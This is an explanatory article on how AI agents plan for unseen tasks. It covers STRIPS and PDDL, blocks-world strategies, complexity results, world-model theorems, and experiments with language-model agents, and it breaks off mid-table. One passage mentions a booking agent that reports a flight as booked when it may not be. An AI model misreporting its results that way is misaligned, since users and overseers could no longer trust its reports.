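# Planning in AI agents: what it takes to solve tasks they have not seen

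## What planning is and what makes a task unseen

Planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal, either before or while acting. Agents are AI systems that act on their surroundings with little human oversight, for instance by editing files, using websites or moving a robot's arm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI "which can make plans to achieve goals". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead defines an agent by its complex tasks, its tools and its independence, and lists autonomous planning as a separate ability. The second definition is safer because a system may act competently for a long time without planning if its training covered the situations it meets. Its lack of planning tends to become apparent when it meets a situation that its training did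 not cover.

### Three blocks on a table

Suppose blocks A and B are on a table and block C is on A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. An arm can pick up one block at a time, as long as that block has nothing on top, and put it on the table or on another block with nothing on top.

A *state* describes everything about the situation at one moment that matters to the task. The starting state here consists of five facts: C is on A, A is on the table, B is on the table, nothing is on B, and nothing is on C. It leaves out the blocks' colour and exact position on the table because they don't affect the task. An *action* is something the agent can do, and a *transition* is the change from one state to the next that an action causes. In the starting state, the arm has three legal actions: put C on the table, put C on B, or put B on C.

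A *goal* is a condition on states, and it need not describe a whole state. Three blocks can be arranged in thirteen ways. Only one has A on B and B on C, but if the goal were only to have B on C, three would satisfy it. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state that satisfies the goal. The plan for this example is harder to find than it looks, and the example is a good test of search methods.

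Nobody would want to write down every transition separately. Thirteen arrangements are manageable, but ten blocks already allow nearly 59 million. The usual remedy is to describe each kind of action once, by what must hold before it and what it changes. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, gave each action a precondition, a delete list of facts that may stop being true, and an add list of facts that become true. In their manner, the move that takes C off A and puts it on B looks like this:

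| Part | Moving C from A to B |
|---|---|
| Precondition | C is on A; nothing is on C; nothing is on B |
| Delete list | C is on A; nothing is on B |
| Add list | C is on B; nothing is on A |

To compute the next state, a program checks that the precondition holds, removes the facts on the delete list and adds those on the add list. The description covers only what the move does, not whether it is sensible.

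The table deliberately has no entry for where A and B stand, although both are still on the table afterwards. An earlier problem solver by Cordell Green needed explicit axioms for everything that an action left alone, such as the position of every object that a walking robot did not touch, and might then have to prove after each step that these things had not changed. This is one form of the frame problem. In *STRIPS*, a technical note from the year before the journal paper, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) proposed naming only the relations that an action affects and assuming that the rest stay the same. This saves work, but the assumption can be false. If moving C shakes the table and B falls over, the description is wrong, and a plan that relies on it may fail.

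STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, was originally a program for a robot that had to rearrange boxes and navigate. In the 1970s Gerald Sussman used the three-block task to expose a weakness in planners, which tended to finish one part of a goal before starting on the next. In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues drew on the STRIPS notation for the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, so that entrants to a new planning competition could work from the same files. Later versions of PDDL added numbers, durations and preferences, but the core is still recognisably the STRIPS notation of 1971.

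### Domains, instances and valid plans

PDDL divides a task in two. The *domain* holds whatever is common to all tasks of a kind: the types of object, the relations that can hold between them and the actions. The *instance* holds one set of objects, one starting state and one goal. An action in the domain refers to variables, written with a question mark, so that a single entry covers every block:

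```
(:action move-to-block
  :parameters (?x ?y ?z)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (clear ?z)
                     (not (= ?x ?z)))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?z) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?z))))
```

Here "clear" means that nothing is on the block. The last precondition looks pedantic, but without it the rules would let the arm put a block on top of itself. Two further actions, for moves onto the table and moves off it, complete the domain. The example then takes three lines:

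```
(:objects A B C)
(:init (on C A) (on-table A) (on-table B) (clear B) (clear C))
(:goal (and (on A B) (on B C)))
```

A *classical planner* is a search program that takes any pair of such files and looks for a plan, with no training on the domain. Classical planning assumes that the planner knows the starting state completely, that each action has exactly one possible result, and that nothing changes except through the agent's own actions, which it takes one at a time.

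A plan is *valid* if every action's precondition holds when the action is taken and the final state satisfies the goal. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) use this standard in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* and give no partial credit, so a plan that breaks a precondition at the last step scores the same as gibberish. A valid plan need not be short. In the example, the arm could begin any valid plan by putting C on B and then back on A. This detour would add two moves and leave the plan valid, and the arm could repeat it any number of times.

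A valid plan is *shortest* if no other valid plan has fewer actions. When actions are weighted differently, people ask for the plan with the lowest total weight instead. Proving that a plan is shortest is much harder than checking that it is valid. A program can check validity by running through the plan once, and VAL is a standard checker for plans in PDDL. Proving that a plan is shortest requires ruling out every shorter sequence, either by trying them all or by an argument that covers them. A planner that only has to find a valid plan can therefore be much faster than one that guarantees the shortest, so a report of how many tasks an agent "solved" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of plan was required.

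### Models, search and policies

Fikes and Nilsson distinguished an operator from its action routine. Executing the routine makes the robot push the box, while applying the operator changes a description of the world inside the program. If the result is no good, the program discards that description and tries something else. Planning is appealing mostly because of this difference, since a real robot arm cannot undo knocking over a tower.

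A *world model* is anything that predicts what state an action will lead to. Examples include PDDL rules, a simulator written as an ordinary program, and a neural network trained to predict the next frame of a video game. The term can have a different meaning in older literature. Fikes and Nilsson, for example, use it for a set of statements describing the present situation, which most people would now call a state.

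*Search* means comparing possible action sequences to find one that works. An agent can try the sequences in a world model or, where mistakes do little harm, in the world itself. In the simplest version, a program applies every legal action to the starting state, then to each resulting state, and continues until a state satisfies the goal. Fikes and Nilsson describe this scheme but reject it because the tree of states grows too large when many actions are available.

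An agent can also reach its goal with a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state. For the three blocks, the policy could be a list of thirteen entries, one for each arrangement, and an agent that had the list could look up each move without searching. If somebody bumped the table halfway through, the agent could look up the new arrangement and continue, whereas a fixed plan might no longer apply. For ten blocks the list would need 59 million entries, so in practice a trained network replaces it, and it is uncertain how the network will behave in states that its training did not include. Many policies assign a probability to each action instead of selecting just one.

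### Agents built on language models

Many of the agents now in use contain a *large language model*, a network that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. On its own, the model answers a prompt and stops. It has no memory between calls and no loop, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026).

A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out intermediate thinking before it answers. Its developers teach it to do so by reinforcement learning: the model makes many attempts, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and training makes attempts like those more likely. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of such agents, split the policy into two factors:

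π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) · π_exec(a | h, z)

Here h is the history of what the agent has observed, thought and done so far, z is its new thinking and a is its action. The first factor is the probability of thinking z given h, and the second is the probability of taking action a given h and z. The formula is the product rule of probability, and it is useful because it separates thinking from acting. A model can write "put C on B, no, that blocks B" in its thinking without moving anything on the table. It may be searching in a world model, using its own predictions in place of PDDL rules, or it may be recalling a similar puzzle. It is not possible to tell which from the text alone.

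A model acts through *tool calls*, which are requests written in a fixed format, for instance to move C from A to B. A program carries out each request and adds the result to the model's next input. That program is part of the *harness*, the software around the model that controls its input, tools and memory. Hugging Face use "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the part that runs the loop, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The wider sense of "harness", which covers everything except the model, is enough for most purposes. As Anthropic point out, a test of an agent always tests the harness and the model together.

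The loop is older than language models. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes it in a form that fits any kind of agent. The environment is in some state and gives the agent an observation, which may reveal only part of that state. For example, a camera directly above the table would show B and C, but not A underneath C. The agent chooses an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns the next observation, perhaps with a signal such as a score or an error message, and the agent updates whatever it keeps in memory. The cycle then repeats. The agent may plan the whole sequence of actions at the start and execute it without using later observations, or it may replan after every observation. Much real behaviour falls between the two.

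Success depends on the final state. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, an agent that reports a finished tower of blocks has satisfied the goal only if A is on B and B is on C.

### Four levels of novelty

An *unseen task* is one that was absent from the agent's training. Unseen tasks vary widely, and we can group them by what has changed from training and what the agent receives when the test begins.

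| Level | What is new | What the agent receives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instance | The objects or the starting state | Rules and goal | An agent that trained on towers of up to five blocks must build one of eight |
| New goal | The kind of goal | Rules and goal | An agent that trained only on single towers must set the blocks out in pairs |
| New domain | The rules, and the goal with them | Rules and goal | An agent that trained on blocks gets the PDDL files for a ferry carrying cars between ports |
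| Unknown rules and goal | The rules and the goal | Neither | An agent faces coloured shapes and a few keys, with no instructions |

The first two levels keep the rules the same. Zhang and colleagues describe a task as a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a test of success within a fixed *environment*, which is their word for the set of rules. A new instance changes the starting conditions, and a new goal changes the goal. PDDL treats both as new instances because the instance file includes the goal, but the distinction is useful because training usually covers a narrow range of goals. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) observes that PDDL has no notation for which instances belong together. That choice is often implicit in the code of a program that generates them. In a standard domain called Spanner, for example, every instance from the usual generator starts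 with all the nuts loose and has the goal of tightening them all. A network could do well on thousands of new Spanner instances without ever facing a different kind of goal.

At the third level, the rules change but the agent can read them. It has no experience of the ferry, but the file contains everything it needs to predict the effect of an action. A change to the software does not always create a new domain. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing environments by what an agent could observe. If someone rewrites the block simulator from scratch and every sequence of moves still produces the same observations and signals, the agent faces the same environment as before.

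At the fourth level, the agent is not told the rules, though they may be no stranger than those at the third. It must act to find out what its actions do, and must also work out what counts as winning. One example is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of games whose players get no instructions in words, according to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026).

Other papers classify generalization differently. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, uses four dimensions, and its "domain" is a line of business such as shopping or travel, much broader than a PDDL domain. *ICLWorld* (2026), which tests whether agents can learn a rule from a demonstration, distinguishes the demonstrated situation, a new instance in the same environment, and the same goal and rule in another environment. None of these schemes is the single correct one, and the boundaries of the four levels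 are also imprecise, particularly for "new domain", since new rules may consist largely of familiar parts.

"Absent from training" is also difficult to apply when the agent contains a language model. Sussman's three blocks appear in textbooks and encyclopedias, so a large model's training data very probably includes both the puzzle and its answer. If so, the task is not unseen at any level for that model, even if its developers never trained it specifically to plan.

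These levels need to be kept separate because results at one do not carry over to the next. Belcamino and colleagues trained a small language model on ten PDDL domains. It produced valid plans for most new instances of those domains, but for none of the instances in two new domains, even though it received the full rules of both. This is good evidence that a model can succeed on new instances but fail in new domains. However, the model was tiny by current standards and the experiment was a single run, so we can't infer much from it about what large reasoning models can do in a new domain.

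Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, tested a small network that completes Sudoku-like grids under varying extra rules. Completing a grid doesn't involve carrying out a plan, but it raises the same question of novelty. One version of the network received a symbolic description of the rules in force, another received two solved grids, and a third received no information about the rules. On new combinations of familiar rules, the network with the description did at least as well as the one with solved grids. On new rules whose components had never appeared together in training, the network with the description did worse than the one with no information, while the solved grids still helped. A researcher who tested only new combinations could therefore recommend the description for new rules, where solved grids work better.

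A claim that an agent "generalises" is incomplete unless it specifies the level of novelty, and preferably also what the training contained. The survey mentions two household agents whose developers both claimed generality, one for handling objects in a variety of rooms and the other for navigating indoors and outdoors. Both claims could be true, but a buyer could not infer much from either about how well that agent would do the other's job.

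## When remembered plans are enough and when an agent must search

An agent that has stored a plan for every task it might meet never has to search. Storing every plan is practical for three blocks, which can be arranged in 13 ways, giving 13 × 13 = 169 pairs of a start and a goal. Ten blocks can be arranged in 58,941,091 ways, so the agent would have to store about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ plans.

The number grows this fast because both the order of the blocks and their division into towers matter. To set out n blocks in k towers, put them in a line in any of n! orders, cut the line into k pieces, and ignore which piece comes first. Adding up over every possible number of towers gives

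arrangements(n) = Σₖ (n! / k!) × C(n − 1, k − 1)

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to place the k − 1 cuts. For three blocks, one tower gives 6 arrangements, two towers give 6 and three towers give 1.

A data centre could hold the table for ten blocks. If each entry contained only the first move, in one byte, the table would take up about 3.5 petabytes, or 175 hard disks of 20 terabytes. Eleven blocks would need nearly 200 times as much space, and twelve would need over 200 times as much as eleven. Somebody would also have to work out all the entries.

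The table can shrink if the agent ignores the blocks' names. Renaming blocks A, B and C as B, C and A doesn't change the task, and ten blocks can be named in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. One entry can cover all of these namings, which leaves roughly a billion entries. Better use of the domain's structure can shrink the table by a much larger factor.

### A strategy in place of the table

The counting argument shows that an agent can't remember every plan, but it may not need to, because it can remember a procedure that produces them. In the blocks domain, the agent can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. Each starting tower already has one block on the table, so taking apart towers with a total of n blocks needs at most n − 1 moves. The bottom block of each goal tower stays where it is, so building needs at most n − 1 more. The total is at most 2(n − 1)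 moves, or 4 for three blocks and 18 for ten. A few lines of code can therefore replace the stored plans for any number of blocks, without search.

This strategy often wastes moves. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, describe a more economical one. A block is in its final position only if everything underneath it is also where the goal requires. The program repeats these steps:

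1. If a free block can go straight to its final position, move it there.
2. Otherwise, if a free block is out of position and the goal doesn't require it to be on another block, move it to the table.
3. Otherwise, pick any free block that is out of position and move it to the table.

The three-block task from the 1970s needs no search. The plan is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. No block starts in its final position, so every plan must move all three, and a plan with three moves is therefore the shortest.

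The program moves each misplaced block at most twice, and every valid plan must move it at least once, so the program's plans are never more than twice the shortest length. Any unnecessary moves come from step 3, which applies when blocks are in each other's way. Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Neither A nor B can go to its final position until the other has moved, so one of them has to be moved to the table first. Gupta and Nau call this a *deadlock*. Either block will do here, but when several deadlocks overlap, the choice can affect the length of the plan. In one of their examples, moving block J to the table breaks three deadlocks, more than any other move, but every plan that does so takes at least 16 moves, while other plans take 15. Breaking the three deadlocks that remain requires moving A, D and G to the table, and those moves would have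 broken J's deadlocks anyway.

The shortest plan is hard to find because it depends on choosing well among deadlocks, and Gupta and Nau proved that finding it is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a program can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the size n of the question. "Is there a plan of at most 15 moves?" is in NP because a program can run through a proposed plan and count the moves. A problem is NP-hard if a quick program could translate every question in NP into it. A quick method for an NP-hard problem would therefore give a quick method for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP.

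NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows in the worst case, and it does not rule out solving large problems in practice. In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux offer a program that finds shortest plans and "copes pretty well with up to about 150 blocks". As early as 1995, they reported finding near-shortest plans for ten thousand blocks in less than a second.

A more serious weakness of strategies is that they depend on the domain's rules. If the table has room for only three towers, unstack-and-rebuild fails because the agent cannot put ten blocks directly on the table. Gupta and Nau give another quick method for this version, but someone had to devise it. If the blocks also differ in size and a large one may not rest on a smaller one, the domain includes the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which 20 discs need 2²⁰ − 1 moves, more than a million. An agent can still solve that puzzle without searching,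 since a short recursive procedure generates the moves. Whether an agent must search depends on whether it has a suitable strategy, and in a new domain it often doesn't.

### What the complexity results imply for a trained agent

Bylander (1994) gives strong reason to think that no fast strategy covers every domain. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, he proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has any plan, however long, is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how much time it takes. It includes all of NP, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it.

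Planning belongs to PSPACE because a program can find out whether a plan exists using little memory, even when the plan itself is too long to store. A task with 100 facts, each true or false, has up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, and a plan might have to pass through a large share of them, which is more than any computer could store. The program tries each state in turn as the halfway point and checks whether one plan of half the length leads to it and another leads from it to the goal. It checks each half the same way, and after about 100 halvings only single actions remain. The program therefore never needs to hold more than about 100 states in memory, though it might run for longer than the age of the universe.

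Planning is among the hardest problems in PSPACE because STRIPS actions can simulate a computer. Bylander represented the computer's memory as facts and each step of its program as a few actions, so that a plan exists exactly when the program accepts its input. Two preconditions and two effects per action are enough. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues still build on this result in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (2026).

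Bylander points out that the result holds for any kind of planner, whether it has the rules as a written list or only as a function that computes the next state. The result also limits trained networks. Consider tasks in which actions can make facts true but never false. A plan for such a task needs no more actions than there are facts, because every useful action makes at least one new fact true. If a network could always pick a correct next action quickly, an agent could follow it for that many steps and quickly find out whether a plan exists. But Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete for these tasks, so if P ≠ NP, every quick network fails on some of them.

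This rules out a perfect general policy but not a very good one, because the hard instances may be rare or contrived. Bylander mentions an analysis of his own in which efficient methods could solve most instances under certain assumptions about how they arise. In many domains every instance is easy, as in the blocks domain when any valid plan will do. Bylander also identifies three restrictions on tasks that make finding a plan quick, but they seem to need quite different algorithms, so an agent can't expect a strategy that works under one restriction to work under another.

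Search takes exponentially long on some of the same instances, so these results don't favour it over a policy, although people sometimes cite them that way. The advantage of search is that it can run longer on harder instances, whereas a network that produces an action in a single pass does about the same amount of computation for every decision. A reasoning model can also do more computation on harder instances, by writing more before it acts.

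### World models in agents that do not search

An agent that acts without search may still need a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can question it can reconstruct the rules of its environment from its choices. Under those conditions, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations of it.

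The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, in which every state is reachable from every other and the agent sees the full state. An action may have several possible outcomes, but their probabilities stay fixed. Given the same goal and circumstances, the agent always makes the same choice. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach this state, then take this action", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. If the agent has a *failure rate* of δ, its chance of success on every goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

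Suppose that the arm is clumsy and that its attempts to put C on B succeed with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this number could offer the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- start by swinging the arm left, then make ten attempts and succeed at most k times;
- start by swinging the arm right, then make ten attempts and succeed more than k times.

The agent must commit itself with its first move. For k = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so an agent that fails only through bad luck swings right. For k = 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 62%, so it swings left. The observer raises k from 0 and notes where the choice changes, which shows that the probability is near 0.7. Richens and colleagues' formula gives (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65, and more attempts would give a finer estimate. For each k, the observer needs to see only the agent's first move. Repeating the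 procedure for every state, action and outcome yields a complete world model.

An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two alternatives are almost equally likely, and this shifts the point at which its choice changes. For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When P is 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
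|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 401 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 901 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

Making the goals four times as deep halves the limit on the model's error. If its goals are deep enough, even an agent with a high failure rate must contain an accurate model, as the last row shows. If an outcome is certain or impossible, as in classical planning, the error is zero at any failure rate below 1. The limit is much less useful for rare events. With a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, it allows an error of nearly 0.005 for an outcome that happens once in a thousand attempts, which is almost five times the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore have no useful estimate of how often the arm breaks a block.

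An agent concerned only with the next state does not need a model. To get C onto B in one move, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If all its actions have the same chance of success, its choice is equally good whether that chance is 10% or 90%, so no observer could work out the chance from what the agent does. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that such an agent's choices put no limit on what the probabilities could be. An agent needs a model when it must compare plans of several steps.

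The theorem does not imply that the agent searches. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right first move for every goal would meet their conditions. The observer could extract the rules from it, even though an agent using it would only look up entries. Nobody could build such a table, because the number of goals grows even faster with depth than the number of block arrangements grows with the number of blocks.

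### How far the theorem's assumptions hold

"General" has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary use. Unstack-and-rebuild solves every instance of the blocks domain, but it cannot handle a goal such as "succeed at most six times in ten", so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also concerns new goals under familiar rules, the second of the four levels of novelty, so it does not show that an agent can handle a new domain.

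*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of the original assumptions and shows that much simpler goals are enough, each with only two sequences to choose between. An observer can ask the agent to choose between one failure and r successes in a row. If the chance of success is 0.7, the agent prefers three successes (34%) to one failure (30%), but prefers one failure to four successes (24%). These two choices place the probability between 0.68 and 0.72. Agents may also choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. Above that, the argument fails because an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives, and its choices would reveal nothing about the probability.

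Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state. It holds even for an agent that sees the same thing in every state, because the goals have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually return to the right state and make its next attempt, so only its first decision matters, and that decision is a calculation of odds. The proof therefore tests whether an agent can compare probabilities more than whether it can find its way. The goals also refer to the true states, so a blind agent can achieve one without any sign that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, a blind agent would need no model. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. This is a substantial reservation because most useful agents have deadlines or limited numbers of actions.

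Other assumptions fail in ordinary settings. A robot that breaks a block can't return to the earlier state, so not every state is reachable from every other. Software changes while agents use it. Few agents have a guaranteed success rate on every goal of a given depth.

Richens and colleagues examined this last point in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then reconstructed the environment's rules from the agents' choices. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most, even though agents at every amount of training failed completely on some goals. The method evidently tolerates agents that violate the proof's assumptions. But the experiment is weak evidence for the larger claim, because these agents had learned an explicit world model and planned with it. It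 shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent designed to have one. Testing whether training produces a model in other agents would require repeating the experiment with agents that learned only a policy.

### Choosing between a policy, a strategy and search

An agent with a world model doesn't have to search. Whether it should search or use remembered plans depends on the situations it will face and how serious its mistakes would be.

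| Choice | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Training covered these rules and similar states and goals; decisions must be fast or errors are cheap to undo | It can fail without warning outside its training |
| General strategy | A known procedure covers every instance, and longer plans are acceptable | A small change in the rules can break it |
| Search | The rules or kinds of goal are new and no strategy is known, the plan must be shortest, or a wrong action is irreversible | It needs an accurate world model and may run out of time |

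It is sensible to look for a strategy first, because a strategy takes little compute to run and people can prove that it works. If there is none, a policy is worth trying wherever training was broad. Policies can achieve a lot under fixed rules, as shown by networks that play strong chess without search. Relying on a policy is risky when the rules change, since the small language model of Belcamino and colleagues solved nothing in its two new domains.

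Searching for a shorter plan makes sense only if the moves saved are worth more than the computing. For a robot arm that takes ten seconds per move, cutting 16 moves to 15 is probably not worth an hour of search, but it may well be if each move is an expensive laboratory procedure.

An agent with a world model does not have to decide in advance whether to search. It can first run the plan from its policy or strategy through the model, and search only if that plan is not valid. Checking a plan is quick even in domains where finding one is very hard. But the check is only as reliable as the model. If the model wrongly predicts that the table has room for ten blocks, the agent will approve a plan that fails at the fourth block.

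## Giving the agent a model of what its actions do

An agent that searches, or that checks its plan before acting, needs a world model that matches its environment. Sometimes the model comes with the task, as when the agent receives PDDL files or can try its plan in a copy of the real system. More often the agent has only a description of the task, or records of past actions and their results. There are four main ways to get a model from these.

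| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model translates a description into PDDL | A complete description of a task that PDDL can express | A few calls to the language model per task | The PDDL describes a slightly different task, and the planner solves that one |
| A language model writes the rules as a program | Written rules, and samples of play for testing the program | From two calls to several hundred, once per domain | The program lacks a rule that the tests never exercise |
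| A network learns to predict from recordings | Many recordings of actions and their results | Training on hundreds of specialised chips, or seconds of computing per action | Predictions become unreliable outside the recordings |
| The language model imagines the outcome itself | A description of the situation, plus recordings if it must be accurate | A call for every imagined action | Predictions are plausible but wrong, or the agent misuses them |

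### Translating a description into PDDL

Classical planners are reliable, but few people can write the PDDL they take as input. In 2023, a system called LLM+P used a language model to translate an English description of the task into PDDL and a classical planner to search for the plan. The language model didn't have to plan, which language models did badly at the time. However, a single mistake in the translation could make the task unsolvable.

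*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added rounds of correction. A language model that acts as coordinator first lists the objects, goals and constraints as structured data, then writes the PDDL files. A planner looks for a plan, and a validator reports errors. The coordinator reads the reports and picks a specialist, another call to a language model with its own instructions. For example, one specialist repairs syntax, and another rereads the specification for constraints missing from the files. The coordinator can also write instructions for a new specialist. After at most four rounds, a last call translates the plan into English.

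La Malfa and colleagues compared this system with the same language models working alone on four domains from PlanBench, a set of planning tasks for testing language models. The last two domains in the table are familiar tasks disguised with different names.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with PDDL | Gemini-3-flash alone | Gemini-3-flash with PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
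| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery blocks | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Obfuscated logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

Translation greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but made no difference to Gemini-3-flash's. GPT-5.4's low scores without translation are probably a poor guide to its ability, since the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same domains without help. The two GPT models may have done different amounts of thinking before they answered. A model that already solves 97% of the tasks has little to gain from translation except the guarantee that a classical planner's plan is valid under the rules in the files.

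That assurance doesn't cover errors in the files themselves. Suppose the translation of the three-block task omits the precondition that nothing is on a block when the arm picks it up. The planner will then find a plan that pulls A out from under C, and the validator will accept it because both programs use the same faulty rules.

Translation also helped less, or did harm, on other kinds of task. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, Gemini-2.5-flash solved 78% of the hard instances alone but only 20% with PDDL. Gemini-3-flash fell from 76% to 68%, while GPT-5-mini rose from about 13% to 34%. These puzzles have corridors of 90 to 100 squares, which PDDL represents as a long list of facts about which squares are adjacent. One wrong fact can block the corridor, which may explain the drops.

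On scheduling tasks, such as fitting meetings into a day, GPT-5.4 did about equally well with and without PDDL. Its score for planning meetings fell from 85.3% to 81.3%, but this difference could be due to inconsistent grading. A language model judged the answers, and when La Malfa and colleagues had it judge the same answers three times, the score on that task varied by up to 12 points.

### Writing the rules as a program

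Standard PDDL has no convenient way to express chance or hidden information, and its descriptions of complicated states become very long. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses Python to describe a survival game with randomly moving zombies. Another reason for the choice is that language models write Python much better than the probabilistic version of PDDL.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, used programs as world models for ten board and card games. They had invented four of the games themselves, so that no language model could have met them in training. The agent received the rules in English, which makes these four games new domains but not games with unknown rules. It prepared for each game as follows:

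1. It collects five complete games of random moves, recording every state, legal move and reward.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the rules and the recordings. It writes Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state, determine what each player can see, and decide when the game is over and who has won.
3. Each recorded move becomes a set of *unit tests*, which are small automatic checks. Given the recorded state and move, for instance, the program must produce the recorded next state.
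4. When a test fails, the error message goes back to the language model, which revises the program. The system keeps several versions and tends to revise those that pass many tests or have had few revisions. It stops when every test passes or after 500 calls.

To choose a move, the agent runs 1,000 simulations in the finished program using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries promising moves more often as results come in. For games with hidden cards, the language model also writes a function that guesses a hidden state consistent with what the player has seen.

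The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. The table lists results in pairs, with the agent moving first and then second, and marks the invented games with an asterisk.

| Game | Calls to write the program | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2 | Won 5% and 0%, drew the rest |
| Connect Four | 2 | Won 100% and 100% |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe* | 2.4 | Won 89% and 93% |
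| Generalised chess* | 5.2 | Won 100% and 100%, mostly by forfeit |
| Backgammon | 16.8 | Won 100% and 100%, all by forfeit |
| Quadranto* | 6 | Won 91% and 75% |
| Hand of War* | 144 | Won 35% and 33%, lost 56% and 62% |
| Leduc poker | 4.4 | Average payoff −0.03 and +1.55 |
| Bargaining | 23 | Average payoff 8.9 against 3.3, and 8.8 against 4.7 |
| Gin rummy | 500 | Average payoff +121 and +123, almost all by forfeit |

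The agent did at least as well as its opponent in nine of the ten games, but some of its wins are less impressive because of forfeits. A player forfeited by attempting an illegal move, and the players had no list of legal moves. Gemini forfeited all 200 games of backgammon and 189 of 200 games of generalised chess. Those results show that a program follows the rules well, but they are not evidence that search found better moves.

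Connect Four is better evidence, since only three of the 200 wins were forfeits. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) repeated that experiment with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Search in a program the model had written won 29 of 30 games against the same model choosing moves directly, even though the model made no illegal moves.

The method failed on gin rummy. After 500 calls, the program still got about a quarter of the test transitions wrong, probably because scoring a hand involves several stages with intricate rules. The agent forfeited 94% of its games against an opponent that searched with the true rules.

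Backgammon is more puzzling. The program predicted 99.93% of test transitions correctly, yet the agent won only 8% and 7% of its games against search with the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two as similarly good across the games and don't fully discuss this exception. It suggests that a world model might be almost perfectly accurate and still be bad for planning.

### How a rare rule escapes random tests

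Aguilar Martín confirmed this suspicion with a modified version of generalised chess. The original is played on a five-by-five board, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general. The modified version adds a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides only 2.5% of random games, because random players usually lose a general or finish with equal pieces. It decides about half of the games between competent players, because they protect their generals.

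Aguilar Martín first measured how much missing the rule weakens search, using a handwritten program that was correct in every other respect. Counting a draw as half a win, search with this program scored 40.4% against search with the true rules, which scored 49.5% against itself. Each figure comes from 2,400 games, and the difference is too large to be chance.

In the next experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote the programs from rules that left out the new one. Nine of the 20 programs passed every test, and for all nine, the new rule had not decided any of the roughly 40 sample games. These programs scored 34.5%. When the written rules were complete, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1%.

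Random tests miss the rule for a simple reason. If a rule shows up in a random game with probability r, the chance that it shows up in none of N independent games is

P(miss) = (1 − r)ᴺ

With r = 0.025, the chances are:

| Sample games | Chance that none shows the rule |
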